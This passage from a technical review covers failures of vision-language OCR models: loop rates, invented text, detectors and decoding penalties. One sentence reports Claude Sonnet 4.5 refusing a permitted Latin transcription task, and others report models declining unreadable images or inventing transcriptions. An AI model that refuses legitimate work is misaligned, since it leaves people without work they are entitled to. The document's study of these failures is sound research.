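A better experiment would give the model the same ten page images in the same order under two conditions, and compare its transcriptions of the tenth page. In the first condition, the researchers should supply a correct transcription of the other nine pages as the model's earlier output, which would be about 12,600 tokens for pages of average length. In the second, the model would have no earlier output. The tenth page would have the same visual tokens and the same place in the input both times. Both runs should start from the first line of the tenth page, so that the model can't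 choose the wrong page.

They should also repeat the experiment at several letter sizes, using the method from *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026). That study rendered text with letters about 6 pixels high, then enlarged the same images so that the letters were 9, 15 and 24 pixels high. Enlargement adds no information, but it gives the model more visual tokens per character. If a long output raises the risk per token only at the smallest size, length and scarce visual evidence probably act together.

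The experiment would need about 1,500 pages per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between page failure rates of 1.5% and 3%.

If the tenth page fails more often after nine correct pages that don't resemble it, the image probably loses influence as the output grows. If it fails more often only when the supplied text contains mistakes, exposure bias is the better explanation. If it fails more often only when the earlier pages resemble it, that suggests the model is confusing similar passages. If the failure rate is the same in every version, the cause is more likely to be on the page itself.

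## How often current systems fail, and what it costs

Researchers have counted loops in dozens of released models but have not agreed on what causes them. Most measured loop rates are below 7% of pages, though a few models loop on 10% of pages or more.

### Loop rates in open models

The widest comparison is the *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which uses 2,165 pages from the Biodiversity Heritage Library. They come from six natural-history volumes in English, German, French and Latin, which experts transcribed by hand for a European digitisation project. Van Strien reports that in the November 2026 edition, 19 of the 26 models looped on at least one page, and the worst looped on more than 6% of pages (at least 130). He counted 84 looped pages (3.9%) for dots.ocr and 55 (2.5%) for OvisOCR2, the model that produced the text about the fox.

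The other seven models never looped, but they may still be capable of it. A model that loops on one page in 720 has about a 5% chance of transcribing 2,165 pages without looping. The pages also came from only six volumes, and pages from the same volume resemble each other, so they test a model less thoroughly than 2,165 unrelated pages would.

*DharmaOCR* reports higher rates on 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, of which 83 are legal and administrative documents and 50 are handwritten. The table shows ten models as their developers released them. The quality score averages two measures of similarity to the correct text, and a perfect transcription scores 1.

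| Model | Loop rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.60% | 0.549 |
| olmOCR 2 | 1.41% | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2.42% | 0.839 |
| Nanonets-OCR2 3B | 2.62% | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 5.65% | 0.829 |
| dots.ocr | 6.85% | 0.738 |
| GLM-OCR | 11.69% | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 11.69% | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 21.98% | 0.196 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.96% | 0.214 |

A low loop rate doesn't guarantee a good transcription. Qwen2.5-VL 3B looped least but scored only 0.549, while Qwen3-VL 8B looped about nine times as often and scored 0.829. The lowest rates also reflect very few pages with loops. A rate of 0.60% is three pages and 1.41% is seven, so the difference could easily be chance. The paper's own fine-tuned models looped on one or two pages.

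*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan, 2026) used much shorter texts, 2,465 images of single handwritten lines. When the models transcribed the images directly, Qwen2.5-VL 7B looped on 1.66% of them and Qwen3-VL 8B on 0.81%. In a second task, the models had to correct Tesseract's faulty transcriptions of the same images, which they were also shown. Qwen2.5-VL looped on 3.37%, Qwen3-VL on 1.42%, and Google's commercial model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 0%.

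Developers sometimes publish failure rates for their own models. *LightOnOCR* (2026) reports a rate of 0.50% for LightOnOCR-2, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the Allen Institute's olmOCR-Bench.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

Both *DharmaOCR* and the Urdu study tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B, and they disagree about which one loops more.

| Model | Portuguese pages | Urdu lines, transcription | Urdu lines, correction |
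|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2.42% | 1.66% | 3.37% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 5.65% | 0.81% | 1.42% |

Qwen3-VL looped more than twice as often as Qwen2.5-VL on the Portuguese pages, but about half as often on the Urdu lines. The two tests differ in language, text length, layout and model settings. For the Urdu test, Yaqoob and colleagues stored the open models' weights at 4 bits each to save memory. They also applied a mild repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared slightly less likely.

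The researchers also counted different things as loops.

| Source | An output counts as a loop if | Output cap in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| van Strien, on the leaderboard | it repeats text until it reaches the cap | 4,096 to 16,384 |
| *DharmaOCR* | it reaches the cap and contains repeated passages | 8,192 |
| Yaqoob and colleagues, transcription | a phrase of one to four words appears at least three times in a row | 128 for the Qwen models |
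| Yaqoob and colleagues, correction | a phrase of two to four words appears at least three times | 128 for the Qwen models |
| *LightOnOCR* | a compression program shrinks it to less than 13% of its size | not given |

The correction task's definition of a loop works only because each image contains a single line. A full page of English usually contains "of the" at least three times, so the same rule would count almost every page as a loop. The rule is also looser than the one for the transcription task, so we can't tell whether Tesseract's faulty text really made the Qwen models loop about twice as often.

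The definitions that involve the cap miss any loop that ends before the output reaches the cap. *DharmaOCR*'s rule could also count correct output as a loop if a long table has repeated entries and more text than the cap allows.

The compression rule detects loops because repetitive text compresses well, but it can miss a loop that follows a correct passage. If 2,000 characters of ordinary text compress to half their size, a loop after them must bring the output to nearly 8,000 characters before the whole output compresses to below 13% of its size.

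A loop rate is therefore most useful for comparing models tested on the same pages with the same rule. Even then, the caps may differ, as they did on the leaderboard.

### Commercial models

Few sources report loop rates for commercial models. *DharmaOCR* gives none for the eight commercial systems it tested, which include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In their Urdu study, Yaqoob and colleagues found no loops in the output of two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, both from mid-2026.

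This result covers very little text. Gemini's transcriptions averaged 19.8 tokens, so all 2,465 together are about as long as 35 average pages from Nougat's test. If Gemini looped at the same rate per token as Nougat, it would have a 59% chance of producing that much text without a loop. But Qwen2.5-VL looped on 41 of the same images, so Gemini is clearly less prone to loops on this material.

The two commercial models sometimes returned nothing instead. In the correction task, Gemini gave one empty output from Tesseract's text and one from the text of UTRNet, a recogniser for printed Urdu. Claude Sonnet 5 gave one from Tesseract's text and two from UTRNet's, even after a retry. In the transcription task, Claude also refused five images, explaining in English that the handwriting was too hard to read. Yaqoob and colleagues found these images unusually difficult even for a fluent reader of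 Urdu. For someone building an archive, a refusal is much easier to deal with than an invented line because it is obvious and adds no false text.

Commercial models can loop, however. Gemini models looped at the dotted lines in German auction catalogues. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) tested transcription of oral-history recordings and examined 12 outputs with very high word error rates. Eight were loops, all from a Gemini model, each repeating one passage between 46 and 3,924 times. We can't infer from this how often Gemini loops on pages, because the input was audio and the researchers looked only at outputs that had scored badly.

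The other four outputs, three of them from GPT-4o, were fluent and on the right subject, but hardly any of their text matched the correct transcription. The researchers didn't check them against the badly degraded recording, so they didn't call them hallucinations.

A model that never loops may still invent whole passages. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports tests from December 2025 in which Gemini 3 Pro transcribed handwritten Latin court cases. It produced acceptable transcriptions of three cases, with fewer than 30% of words wrong, and returned nothing for two. For nine others, its transcriptions had the wrong number of lines, and the researchers found that it had written text that was not in the manuscript. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the task, and Grok 4.1 invented a transcription. These models are no longer the newest, and progress had been quick. The earlier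 Gemini 2.5 Pro had not produced any reasonable transcriptions.

Open models can fail in the same way. In the Urdu test, InternVL3.5-8B wrote grammatical Urdu unrelated to the handwriting, a failure that counting repetition loops would miss. Its average character error rate was 106%, whereas a model that returned nothing for every image would have scored 100%.

### Low error rates and changed meanings

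The average error rate can miss the most harmful inventions, and Gardella and colleagues' tests on Uruguayan documents produced several examples. The documents come from an archive of more than 3 million microfilmed pages, mostly from the dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Historians and human rights investigators use the archive to identify victims and reconstruct what the state did to them. The national human rights institution authorised the release of 175 pages, which reviewers had checked for sensitive personal information. The scans are purely black and white, with a lot of noise.

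Because of the archive's privacy rules, the researchers tested only systems they could run on their own computers, which excluded commercial models. The 18 configurations were four traditional OCR systems, ten vision-language models specialised for documents, and four configurations of general-purpose models. Where a model accepted a free-form prompt, the researchers told it to preserve the original spelling and not to invent missing text.

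Gardella and colleagues sort the failures into four types: incomplete transcriptions, which include loops; silently corrected spelling; spurious additions, such as extra names in lists; and substitutions or insertions that change the meaning. Incomplete transcriptions generally raise the error rate, but a changed name may hardly affect it. The study gives examples of the four types but doesn't count how often each occurs.

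A few failures could explain why Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had the best median character error rate but only the tenth-best mean. If its other pages averaged 2% error, either about 16 empty outputs or a single loop that added text 16 times the length of its page would produce that mean.

The same configuration ranks first again by mean *word* error rate, at 15.12%. Loops of dots might explain the difference, because a run of 5,000 dots without spaces counts as 5,000 wrong characters but only one wrong word.

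### A thousand pages

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pages of 2,000 characters each, and a model gets 1% of the characters wrong on every page. On five pages, it also loops after the last line and adds 60,000 characters, which raises the error rate on each of those pages to about 3,000%. The mean for the collection is then

(995 × 1% + 5 × 3,000%) / 1,000 ≈ 16%

The next table compares this with the effect of an invented twelve-letter name. The last column uses the catastrophic rate, which is the share of samples with a character error rate above 50%. This measure comes from *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026), a benchmark for the script used to write Hindi.

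| What goes wrong, besides the usual 1% | Mean | Median | Catastrophic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Loops on 5 pages | 16% | 1% | 0.5% |
| An invented name on 1 page | 1.0006% | 1% | 0% |
| An invented name on 100 pages | 1.06% | 1% | 0% |

One loop raises the mean character error as much as 5,000 invented names would. Neither failure shows up in the median, and only the loops show up in the catastrophic rate. No summary of character errors is likely to reveal invented names, because each one counts no more than twelve stray letters. Gardella and colleagues suggest marking the names, dates and other key facts in the correct text and scoring those separately.

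Loops can have just as large an effect in a real test. On Devanagari, DeepSeek-OCR had the lowest median error rate of all the systems, between 1.2% and 1.5%. But its error rate over the whole set was 51.9% on low-resolution images and 111.8% on blurred ones, because the model looped on 2% to 3% of the samples and produced up to 71.6 times as much text as it should have. The paper therefore recommends reporting the median and the catastrophic rate alongside the mean.

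The Buddhist Digital Resource Center's *Tibetan OCR Leaderboard* caps each page's error rate at 100%, which would reduce the mean in the example above from 16% to 1.5%. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard* divides the total errors in the collection by the total characters, so it can include blank pages. If its 2,165 pages averaged 2,000 characters, the 68,519 characters that OvisOCR2 wrote on the blank 1881 leaf would add 1.6 percentage points to the model's overall error rate. The board also reports loops and nearly empty pages in separate columns, so readers can see where such an increase comes from.

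A better average score can also come mostly from a few pages. *Typhoon OCR 2* reports that average edit distance on one benchmark fell after reinforcement learning, and attributes 84% of the fall to about 14 pages that had previously failed. Some of those failures were loops, but on a photographed page from a Thai textbook the earlier version had returned only the page number, a failure that a loop count would have missed.

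### What loops cost

Loops use far more computing time than their number suggests. If a share r of pages loops until the output cap of L tokens, and the other pages average A tokens, the loops account for this share of everything the model writes:

rL / (rL + (1 − r)A)

With output capped at 16,384 tokens per page, OvisOCR2 looped on 2.5% of the leaderboard's pages. If its normal pages averaged 1,400 tokens, the loops made up about 23% of its output. A cap of 4,096 would have reduced this to 7%, but would have been more likely to cut off long pages.

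*DharmaOCR* measured how repetition loops affect running time. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-VL 7B on three sets of documents, with up to 30 requests at once on a single graphics processor and a cap of 8,192 tokens. They calculated how long each job would have taken if every looping request had lasted as long as an average healthy one. They also compared how long healthy requests took with and without a loop running at the same time.

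| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual running time | 21.7 minutes | 11.2 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Estimated time without loops | 19.5 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Reduction | 10.1% | 3.6% | 42.5% |
| Average healthy request, no loop running | 54.6 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 9.9 seconds |
| Average healthy request, loop running | 73.2 seconds | 52.8 seconds | 11.4 seconds |

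The 42.5% reduction depends partly on the small size of the job. In dataset 3, the requests that did not loop finished nearly three minutes before the end, and the processor spent the remaining time on loops alone. In a large job, new pages would use the free capacity while the loops continued. The same three-minute delay at the end of a ten-hour job would be only 0.5% of the running time.

Requests that weren't looping took 34%, 71% and 15% longer, on average, while a loop was running. *DharmaOCR* attributes this to shared memory. The software stores vectors for every token of every unfinished request in the processor's memory so that it doesn't have to repeat earlier calculations. A normal page soon finishes and frees its space, but a loop keeps taking more until it reaches the cap, so fewer pages fit in memory at once.

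A loop of 8,192 tokens ends up using almost six times as much memory for its output as a page of 1,400 tokens. If the speed is constant, it also runs almost six times as long. The loop therefore uses about 34 times as much of the shared capacity, measured as memory multiplied by time.

A shortage of memory may not explain the whole slowdown, however. The processor also has to read the stored vectors at each step, so a long output adds work even when there is enough memory. A healthy request that is slow for other reasons, such as a dense page, also has more time to overlap with a loop, which could make loops look more harmful to other requests than they are.

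The estimated reductions in running time come only from shortening the looping requests. They don't include any speedup in the healthy requests that ran beside them, or the work of detecting loops and processing the failed pages again.

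## Detecting failures from the output, the model's scores or the page

A program can look for failures in the finished text, in the scores the decoder computed while writing, or in the page image. The finished text is almost always available and is enough to find most loops. A program can use the scores to catch a loop while the model is still writing it, but a saved transcription doesn't include them. Fluent invented text looks normal in the output and often in the scores too, so finding it usually means comparing it with the page image.

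### Nougat's loop detector

A search for exact repeats would miss some of Nougat's loops, because the model sometimes changed a word or counted upwards. Blecher and colleagues therefore built a detector that ignores the words. At each step it records only the highest raw score, which belongs to the token that greedy decoding chooses. It then calculates two variances:

W(x) = variance of the highest scores over the 15 tokens starting at position x

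V(x) = variance of W from position x to the end of the output

If V falls below 6.75 and stays there until the end, the detector classifies the output as a loop.

A loop lowers V because the same scores keep recurring. Suppose the model repeats a five-token phrase whose highest scores are 20, 24, 22, 26 and 23. Any 15 consecutive tokens then contain exactly three copies of each score, so W is always 4 and V is 0. In ordinary text, W varies more, since a run of predictable words may give a low W and a line of names a high one. If W took the values 2, 9, 4 and 13, V would be 18.5.

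In real loops, W can vary a little as the window moves. The fox sentence, for example, takes about eleven tokens, so a window of 15 covers one pass and part of the next. If the model repeats a long paragraph, each window covers only a small part of it. The detector then depends on the scores becoming more even, which is likely once self-reinforcement has pushed the score of every copied token close to its ceiling.

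The full test measures to the end of the output, so it can't run while Nougat is still writing. During that time, the detector uses only the last 200 tokens and halves the threshold to 3.375. It then runs the full test once the output is complete. If a loop began at token 1,000, stopping it at token 1,200 would save about 2,900 of the 4,096 tokens that Nougat would otherwise write.

Blecher and colleagues plot the signal for one looping output and one normal output, but don't report how many loops the detector misses or how many good pages it flags. A table with dozens of identical cells would probably flatten the signal too. The threshold is also specific to Nougat. If another model's scores were spread twice as widely, W would be four times as large and V 16 times as large.

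### Three checks on the saved text

The full response from the model's server usually includes the reason each output ended, and "length" means the output reached the cap. Van Strien designed three checks for people who have only the text, perhaps because a vendor produced it or a script discarded everything else.

The simplest check compares the lengths of all the outputs in a batch. Normal pages vary in length, but all pages that reach the token cap end at the same count, so if two or more outputs share the highest count, that count is probably the cap. This check doesn't require knowing the cap in advance, but it fails if only one page reached the cap or if two normal pages tie for the longest.

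If the cap is known, a program can convert each saved text back into tokens and compare the count with the cap. The new count can differ from the original. With an exact match, van Strien missed 9 of the 84 looped pages from dots.ocr, but allowing a difference of eight tokens caught them all. The loops still missed in other models' output were mostly extreme, such as a single character repeated thousands of times, probably because the tokeniser combines several of these characters into one token where the model had written them separately.

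It can be difficult to find out afterwards what cap a run used. Van Strien collected every limit he could find in the configuration files and documentation of 70 OCR models. None of the configuration files gave the cap that a run had used, and the documentation gave it for only 7 of 19 runs. Example code often had a small value such as 512, and assuming that cap would make many normal pages look cut off.

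The remaining check needs only the output text. It compresses the last 500 characters and flags the page if they shrink to less than 30% of their original size. Compression programs replace a string that has already appeared with a short reference to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks a lot. The end of the fox page shrank to 11.6% of its original size. Compressing only the end keeps correct text earlier on the page from hiding a loop. The check ignores outputs shorter than 3,000 characters.

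OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper used a similar test four years earlier. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Whisper transcribes long recordings in 30-second segments and retries a segment if its text compresses by a factor of more than 2.4. It also retries if the average log probability of the tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% per token. The compression test can catch loops that the probability test would miss, because the tokens in a loop tend to have very high probabilities.

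The table shows how van Strien's checks performed on the pages of the *BHL OCR Leaderboard*. Nearly all the leaderboard pages that reached the cap were loops, so he could test all three checks on the same pages.

| Check | Pages found | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| Shared maximum, with the server's token counts | 768 of 768 | 0 |
| Shared maximum, with counts from the saved text | 719 of 749 | 0 |
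| Token count close to a known cap | 721 of 749 | 0 |
| Compression of the last 500 characters | 736 of 749 | 51 in about 40,000 normal pages |

The token counts worked so well partly because the caps were far above the length of a real page. For dots.ocr and OvisOCR2, the longest normal page used no more than half the cap. The test also can't show how well the compression check finds loops that end before the cap.

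### Tables, dot leaders and counting loops

The compression check measures repetition, whether from the model or the page. A correct transcription of a table may end with row after row of empty cells, each with the same formatting tags. If the tags for one cell take nine characters, about 55 empty cells fill the last 500 characters. Van Strien read 12 of the false flags in a second collection, and 11 were tables.

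Dot leaders cause the same problem. DeepSeek-OCR 2 correctly transcribed an index page from a 1907 book on British birds, but dots and spaces made up 76% of the last 500 characters, and those 500 characters compressed to 22.8% of their original size. The model had stopped by itself after 1,490 tokens, well below its 4,096-token cap, so a token count would have shown that it was not stuck in a loop.

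A compression check can miss counting loops because every line has a new number, so the program can't replace the whole line with a reference to an earlier one. Replacing every digit with the same symbol before compressing would help if only the numbers changed, but it would also make genuine numbered lists look more repetitive. A token count will find a counting loop if the loop runs to the token cap.

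The check can also miss a long repeated passage. If a model repeats a paragraph of 600 characters, the last 500 characters of the output don't contain any part of it twice. Compressing a longer section would catch this loop but would include more of the correct text before it. The thresholds may also need adjusting for other scripts. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, each Devanagari character takes three bytes, and the first two are almost always the same or nearly the same. Normal Hindi text should therefore compress better than normal English and come closer to the threshold.

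Token counts and compression answer different questions, so using both is better than using either alone.

| | The end is repetitive | The end is not repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the cap | probably a loop | probably a long page that was cut off, possibly a counting loop |
| Stopped before the cap | probably a table or dot leaders, possibly a short loop | no sign of a loop |

A cut-off page needs a higher output cap, whereas a loop needs another attempt or a different model. The two are hardest to tell apart when a long table reaches the cap. Van Strien found that tables of numbers reached a cap of 4,096 tokens, and both checks would flag a table as a loop if it broke off among empty cells.

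### How many flagged pages are really loops

On the leaderboard pages, the compression check flagged 736 loops and 51 normal pages, so 94% of its flags were correct. This share is called the precision, and it depends on how common loops are:

precision = r × c / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of pages that loop, c is the share of loops the check catches, and f is the share of normal pages it flags by mistake. In van Strien's data, r was about 1.8%, c was 98.3% and f was 0.13%.

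If a better model loops on only 0.2% of pages, 200 out of 100,000 pages contain loops, and the same check catches about 197 of them. It also flags about 127 of the 99,800 normal pages, so only 197 of the 324 flags are correct, a precision of 61%.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because van Strien chose the thresholds using the same pages he tested them on. When he instead chose them using all but one of the models and tested them on the remaining one, they caught slightly more loops but flagged nearly three times as many normal pages. The second collection was even harder. Its 7,650 outputs, from books, an encyclopaedia and typewritten documents, included 412 loops.

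| Test | Loops caught | Normal pages flagged | Precision in the test | Precision if 0.2% of pages loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, same pages used to set thresholds | 98.3% | 0.13% | 94% | 61% |
| Leaderboard, tested on models left out | 99.6% | 0.36% | 84% | 36% |
| Second collection | 95.1% | 1.04% | 84% | 16% |

With a precision of 16%, a person would need to inspect only about 1,200 pages out of 100,000 to find 190 of the 200 loops. The same precision would be a serious problem if a program deleted flagged pages automatically, because most of the deleted pages would be correct, and many of them would be tables.

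### Malformed layout boxes

Some models record where each block of text is on the page, which a program can check. ÉCLAIR, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, writes the coordinates of a block's top-left corner, then its text, the coordinates of its bottom-right corner and a label such as "table" or "footnote". *ÉCLAIR* (Karmanov, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rejects any block that doesn't follow this format exactly, has an unknown label, or has a bottom-right corner that isn't below and to the right of the top-left one.

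This check should work well when the model gets stuck inside a block. If the model repeats a sentence until the output ends, it never writes the closing coordinates, and the block is invalid. The program can remove that block and keep the rest of the page. But the removed block may begin with correct text, and a long page cut off in the middle of a paragraph also ends with an incomplete block. The check would also miss a model that repeats whole blocks with valid coordinates.

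Karmanov and colleagues report a substantial reduction in hallucinations but give no figures. Their examples of rejected text are repetition loops. The program checks that a box's coordinates make sense but not that the box contains any print, so an invented sentence with sensible coordinates would pass even on a blank page.

### Invented text and the model's confidence

The names that models added to the Uruguayan lists would pass all these checks, since a plausible name doesn't repeat anything, add much length or break the format. The models' scores could help if they were lower for invented words. Gardella and colleagues suggest investigating this but did not test it.

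Averaging the log probabilities of all the tokens on a page would do little to reveal a short invention. Suppose a model gives each of 1,400 tokens a probability of 98%, then adds an invented four-token name at 50% per token. The average log probability moves only from −0.020 to −0.022. A program would have to check each word separately, and even then the language prior could give an invented word a high probability.

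Comparing each token's probability with and without the image should help expose such words, but no single rule would work for every model. In *Reading or Guessing?*, a low contribution from the image was a sign of wrong words in olmOCR 2's Greek transcriptions but not in Qwen3-VL 8B's. When the models wrote Latin letters in place of Greek ones, the image contributed a lot in all three models tested. The method also requires a second run without the image, and the researchers could not get a valid comparison for the other two models in their study.

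Signs of uncertainty may be easier to find in a model's internal activity than in its final scores. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of deciding when to withhold two models' answers to questions about text in images and videos. The most successful method used probes, small networks trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. The table shows how often each method let through a correct answer or withheld a wrong one.

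| Method | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to say "I don't know" if unsure | 42.7% | 50.4% |
| Ask the model to rate its answer from 1 to 5 | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Average token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Majority vote of five probes | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Qwen2.5-VL answered every question, so the instruction to say "I don't know" apparently had no effect. It was right 42.7% of the time, so withholding every answer would have been the right decision 57.3% of the time. Using token probability to decide which answers to withhold improved on that by less than 10 percentage points.

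The probes were better but did not always transfer to new material. When Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL's probes on questions about charts, maps and web pages, the probes made the right decision only 53.7% of the time on the other three datasets, compared with 68.0% for agreement among answers. After training on a much more varied OCR dataset, the probes did better than agreement, at 66.8% compared with 63.1%.

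The answers in this study had at most 128 tokens, and the probes averaged the model's internal activity over the whole answer. On a page of 1,400 tokens, an invented four-token name would contribute only 0.3% of that average. Detecting it would require probes that work word by word, trained on examples of words that models had invented.

### Several readings of the same image

The Geometric Risk Controller tests whether a transcription stays the same when the image changes slightly. In *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the model the original image and four copies that are slightly shifted, cropped or resized. They keep the model, prompt and greedy decoding the same. The model should write the same thing each time if it is reading the print, but if it is guessing, its guess may change with the position of the letters.

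The controller first removes differences in spacing and, where appropriate, capital letters. It then discards any reading that is too long for the area of print in the image, which catches most runaway outputs. It accepts the most common remaining reading only if all of these conditions hold:

- At least three readings remain.
- One reading is more common than every other.
- At least half of the remaining readings match it exactly.
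- The average edit distance from it is no more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Otherwise the controller abstains, releasing no text and leaving the image for a person or another system. For example, if four readings are "Silva" and one is "Silvo", 80% match and the average edit distance is 0.04, so the controller releases "Silva". At the strictest setting, 90% of the readings must match, so all five would have to agree and the controller would abstain.

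Gong and colleagues tested three models on two standard collections of photographed words and short pieces of text. In the table, a runaway error is an output with a character error rate (CER) of at least 200%.

| Model and collection | Refused | Refused at the strictest setting | Mean CER, all outputs | Mean CER, released outputs | Runaway errors per 1,000, all outputs | Runaway errors per 1,000, released outputs |
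|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3, IIIT5K | 10.5% | 32.3% | 110.5% | 8.4% | 33.7 | 0.3 |
| LLaVA-Phi3, ICDAR 2013 | 11.0% | 31.7% | 147.4% | 9.3% | 35.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, IIIT5K | 5.1% | 17.5% | 7.4% | 3.7% | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ICDAR 2013 | 7.0% | 18.0% | 20.1% | 3.7% | 16.4 | 1.8 |
| GLM-OCR, IIIT5K | 4.3% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| GLM-OCR, ICDAR 2013 | 3.8% | 9.0% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.8 | 0.9 |

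The controller helped most with LLaVA-Phi3, a general-purpose model that often made runaway errors. On the 3,000 images in IIIT5K, it reduced these errors from about 101 to one. GLM-OCR, a specialised OCR model, made few runaway errors on its own, and the controller reduced its mean error by a third.

Refusing difficult images lowers the error rate on the rest under almost any sensible rule, so Gong and colleagues compared the controller with a rule that refused about as many images because of low token probability. The controller had lower mean error and fewer runaway errors in every case. For LLaVA-Phi3 on IIIT5K, the probability rule let through 19.6 runaway errors per 1,000 outputs, while the controller let through 0.3.

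The comparison is not exact, however. For GLM-OCR on ICDAR 2013, the probability rule let through 5.8 runaway errors per 1,000 outputs, but the full collection had only 1.8. Withholding 4% of the images can't triple the rate among the rest, so the two figures probably come from different sets of images.

Five readings took 4.5 times as long as one, and seven readings gave almost the same results as five. Gong and colleagues suggest using the controller only for uncertain or important images.

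The refusal rates apply to single words and short pieces of text, not to whole pages. If a model gives five identical readings of 99% of words, and words vary independently, it will give five identical readings of a 300-word page only about 5% of the time. The controller would have to match up smaller parts of each transcription, such as lines, and compare those. Gong and colleagues propose something similar for longer text but have not tested it.

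Shifting a page may still expose failures, since Zhuang and colleagues found that shifts of up to 16 pixels could turn a failed DeepSeek-OCR transcription into a nearly perfect one. Checking the transcription's length against the amount of print could also work on whole pages. This check would reject OvisOCR2's output for the blank 1881 leaf.

*Reading or Guessing?* found that rejecting outputs by length did not improve any system's median error rate in Greek or Arabic. But the median is a poor way to judge such a check, because correcting a single page would hardly change it, and olmOCR 2 had repetition loops on one Greek page in 90 (1.1%).

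### What agreement can't rule out

A model can make the same mistake every time. For LLaVA-Phi3 on IIIT5K, only 76.7% of the readings the controller released were completely correct, even though most of the five readings had agreed. The controller still separated easy images from hard ones, since only 13.2% of the readings it refused were correct.

Shifting the image between readings is least likely to reveal an error when the model's language prior strongly favours one answer. In the Uruguayan documents, Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, although it kept the misspelled "permamentes". The prior favours the correct spelling wherever the word appears in the image, so five readings could easily contain the same silent correction. An omission can also go undetected if the model skips the same paragraph each time.

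Comparing transcriptions from different models should help, because the models don't all make the same mistakes. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that measures how similar several models' transcriptions are, accepts the result if they agree closely, and otherwise sends the image to a stronger model. This would probably have flagged the unreadable parts of the Uruguayan documents, where different models supplied different words.

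However, different models can also agree on text that is not on the page, as OvisOCR2 and three others did with the fox sentence. Agreement is better evidence when there are many possible mistakes, because two models that each invent a surname will rarely choose the same one. It is weaker evidence for a misspelling such as "prbolem", which any two models that correct it will change to "problem".

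Gardella and colleagues suggest combining vision-language models with traditional OCR, since the two may fail in different places. For example, docTR kept the spelling "avejas", so comparing its output with Qwen 3.6's would have exposed Qwen's correction. But docTR's median word error rate on these documents was 25%, so a comparison would flag about one word in four on a typical page, mostly because of docTR's errors. Comparing only names and dates would leave far fewer differences for a person to check against the scan.

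## Reducing failures: decoding rules or further training

Anyone who runs an OCR model can change its decoding rule, the rule for choosing tokens, in a few minutes without retraining the model. Further training takes data and computing time, but it can change the probabilities that lead to a loop. It can also teach a model to use the image, whereas most decoding rules rely only on the text generated so far. Such rules can't distinguish a loop from a price list or form that really repeats.

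### Penalising or banning repetition

A *repetition penalty* lowers the raw score of every token that has already appeared. The usual version divides positive scores by a number slightly above 1 and multiplies negative scores by it. Suppose the decoder is about to copy a token with a score of 20, and the best unused token scores 15. A penalty of 1.1 reduces the 20 to 18.2, so the decoder still copies. A penalty of 1.4 reduces it to 14.3, and the decoder writes the new token instead.

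The right repetition penalty depends on the model. Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 10 and 5 give the same probabilities as 20 and 15. But dividing the repeated token's score by a penalty of 1.4 lowers 20 to 14.3, which is below 15, while it lowers 10 only to 7.1, which is still above 5. The same penalty could therefore break loops in one model but not in another.

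The penalty also affects text that should repeat. If a surname appears on forty lines of a register, the penalty favours a different surname on every line after the first. A related rule, the frequency penalty, subtracts a fixed amount from a word's score for each earlier appearance. At 0.1 per appearance, a word that has occurred 60 times loses 6 points, enough to cancel odds of 400 to 1 in its favour. Mild penalties do less harm to text that should repeat, but they are also less effective against loops. In the Urdu handwriting test, both Qwen models still looped with a mild repetition penalty.

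An *n-gram ban* is stricter. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and the ban gives a token zero probability if it would complete an n-gram that is already in the output. Here is a small auction list to transcribe:

| Lot | Item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | chair | sold |
| 2 | chair | sold |
| 3 | table | unsold |

Suppose the model separates cells with commas, and each word, number, comma and line break is one token. Suppose also that the rule bans repeated sequences of four tokens. The decoder has written the row for lot 1 correctly and is now starting the row for lot 2.

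| Correct next token | Four-token sequence it would complete | Already in the output? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | comma, sold, line break, 2 | no |
| comma | sold, line break, 2, comma | no |
| chair | line break, 2, comma, chair | no |
| comma | 2, comma, chair, comma | no |
| sold | comma, chair, comma, sold | yes, in the row for lot 1 |

Even if the decoder has read the page correctly and given "sold" a probability of 99%, the ban forces it to write something else. It is likely to write "unsold", the other word that belongs in that column, so the record is false but looks normal.

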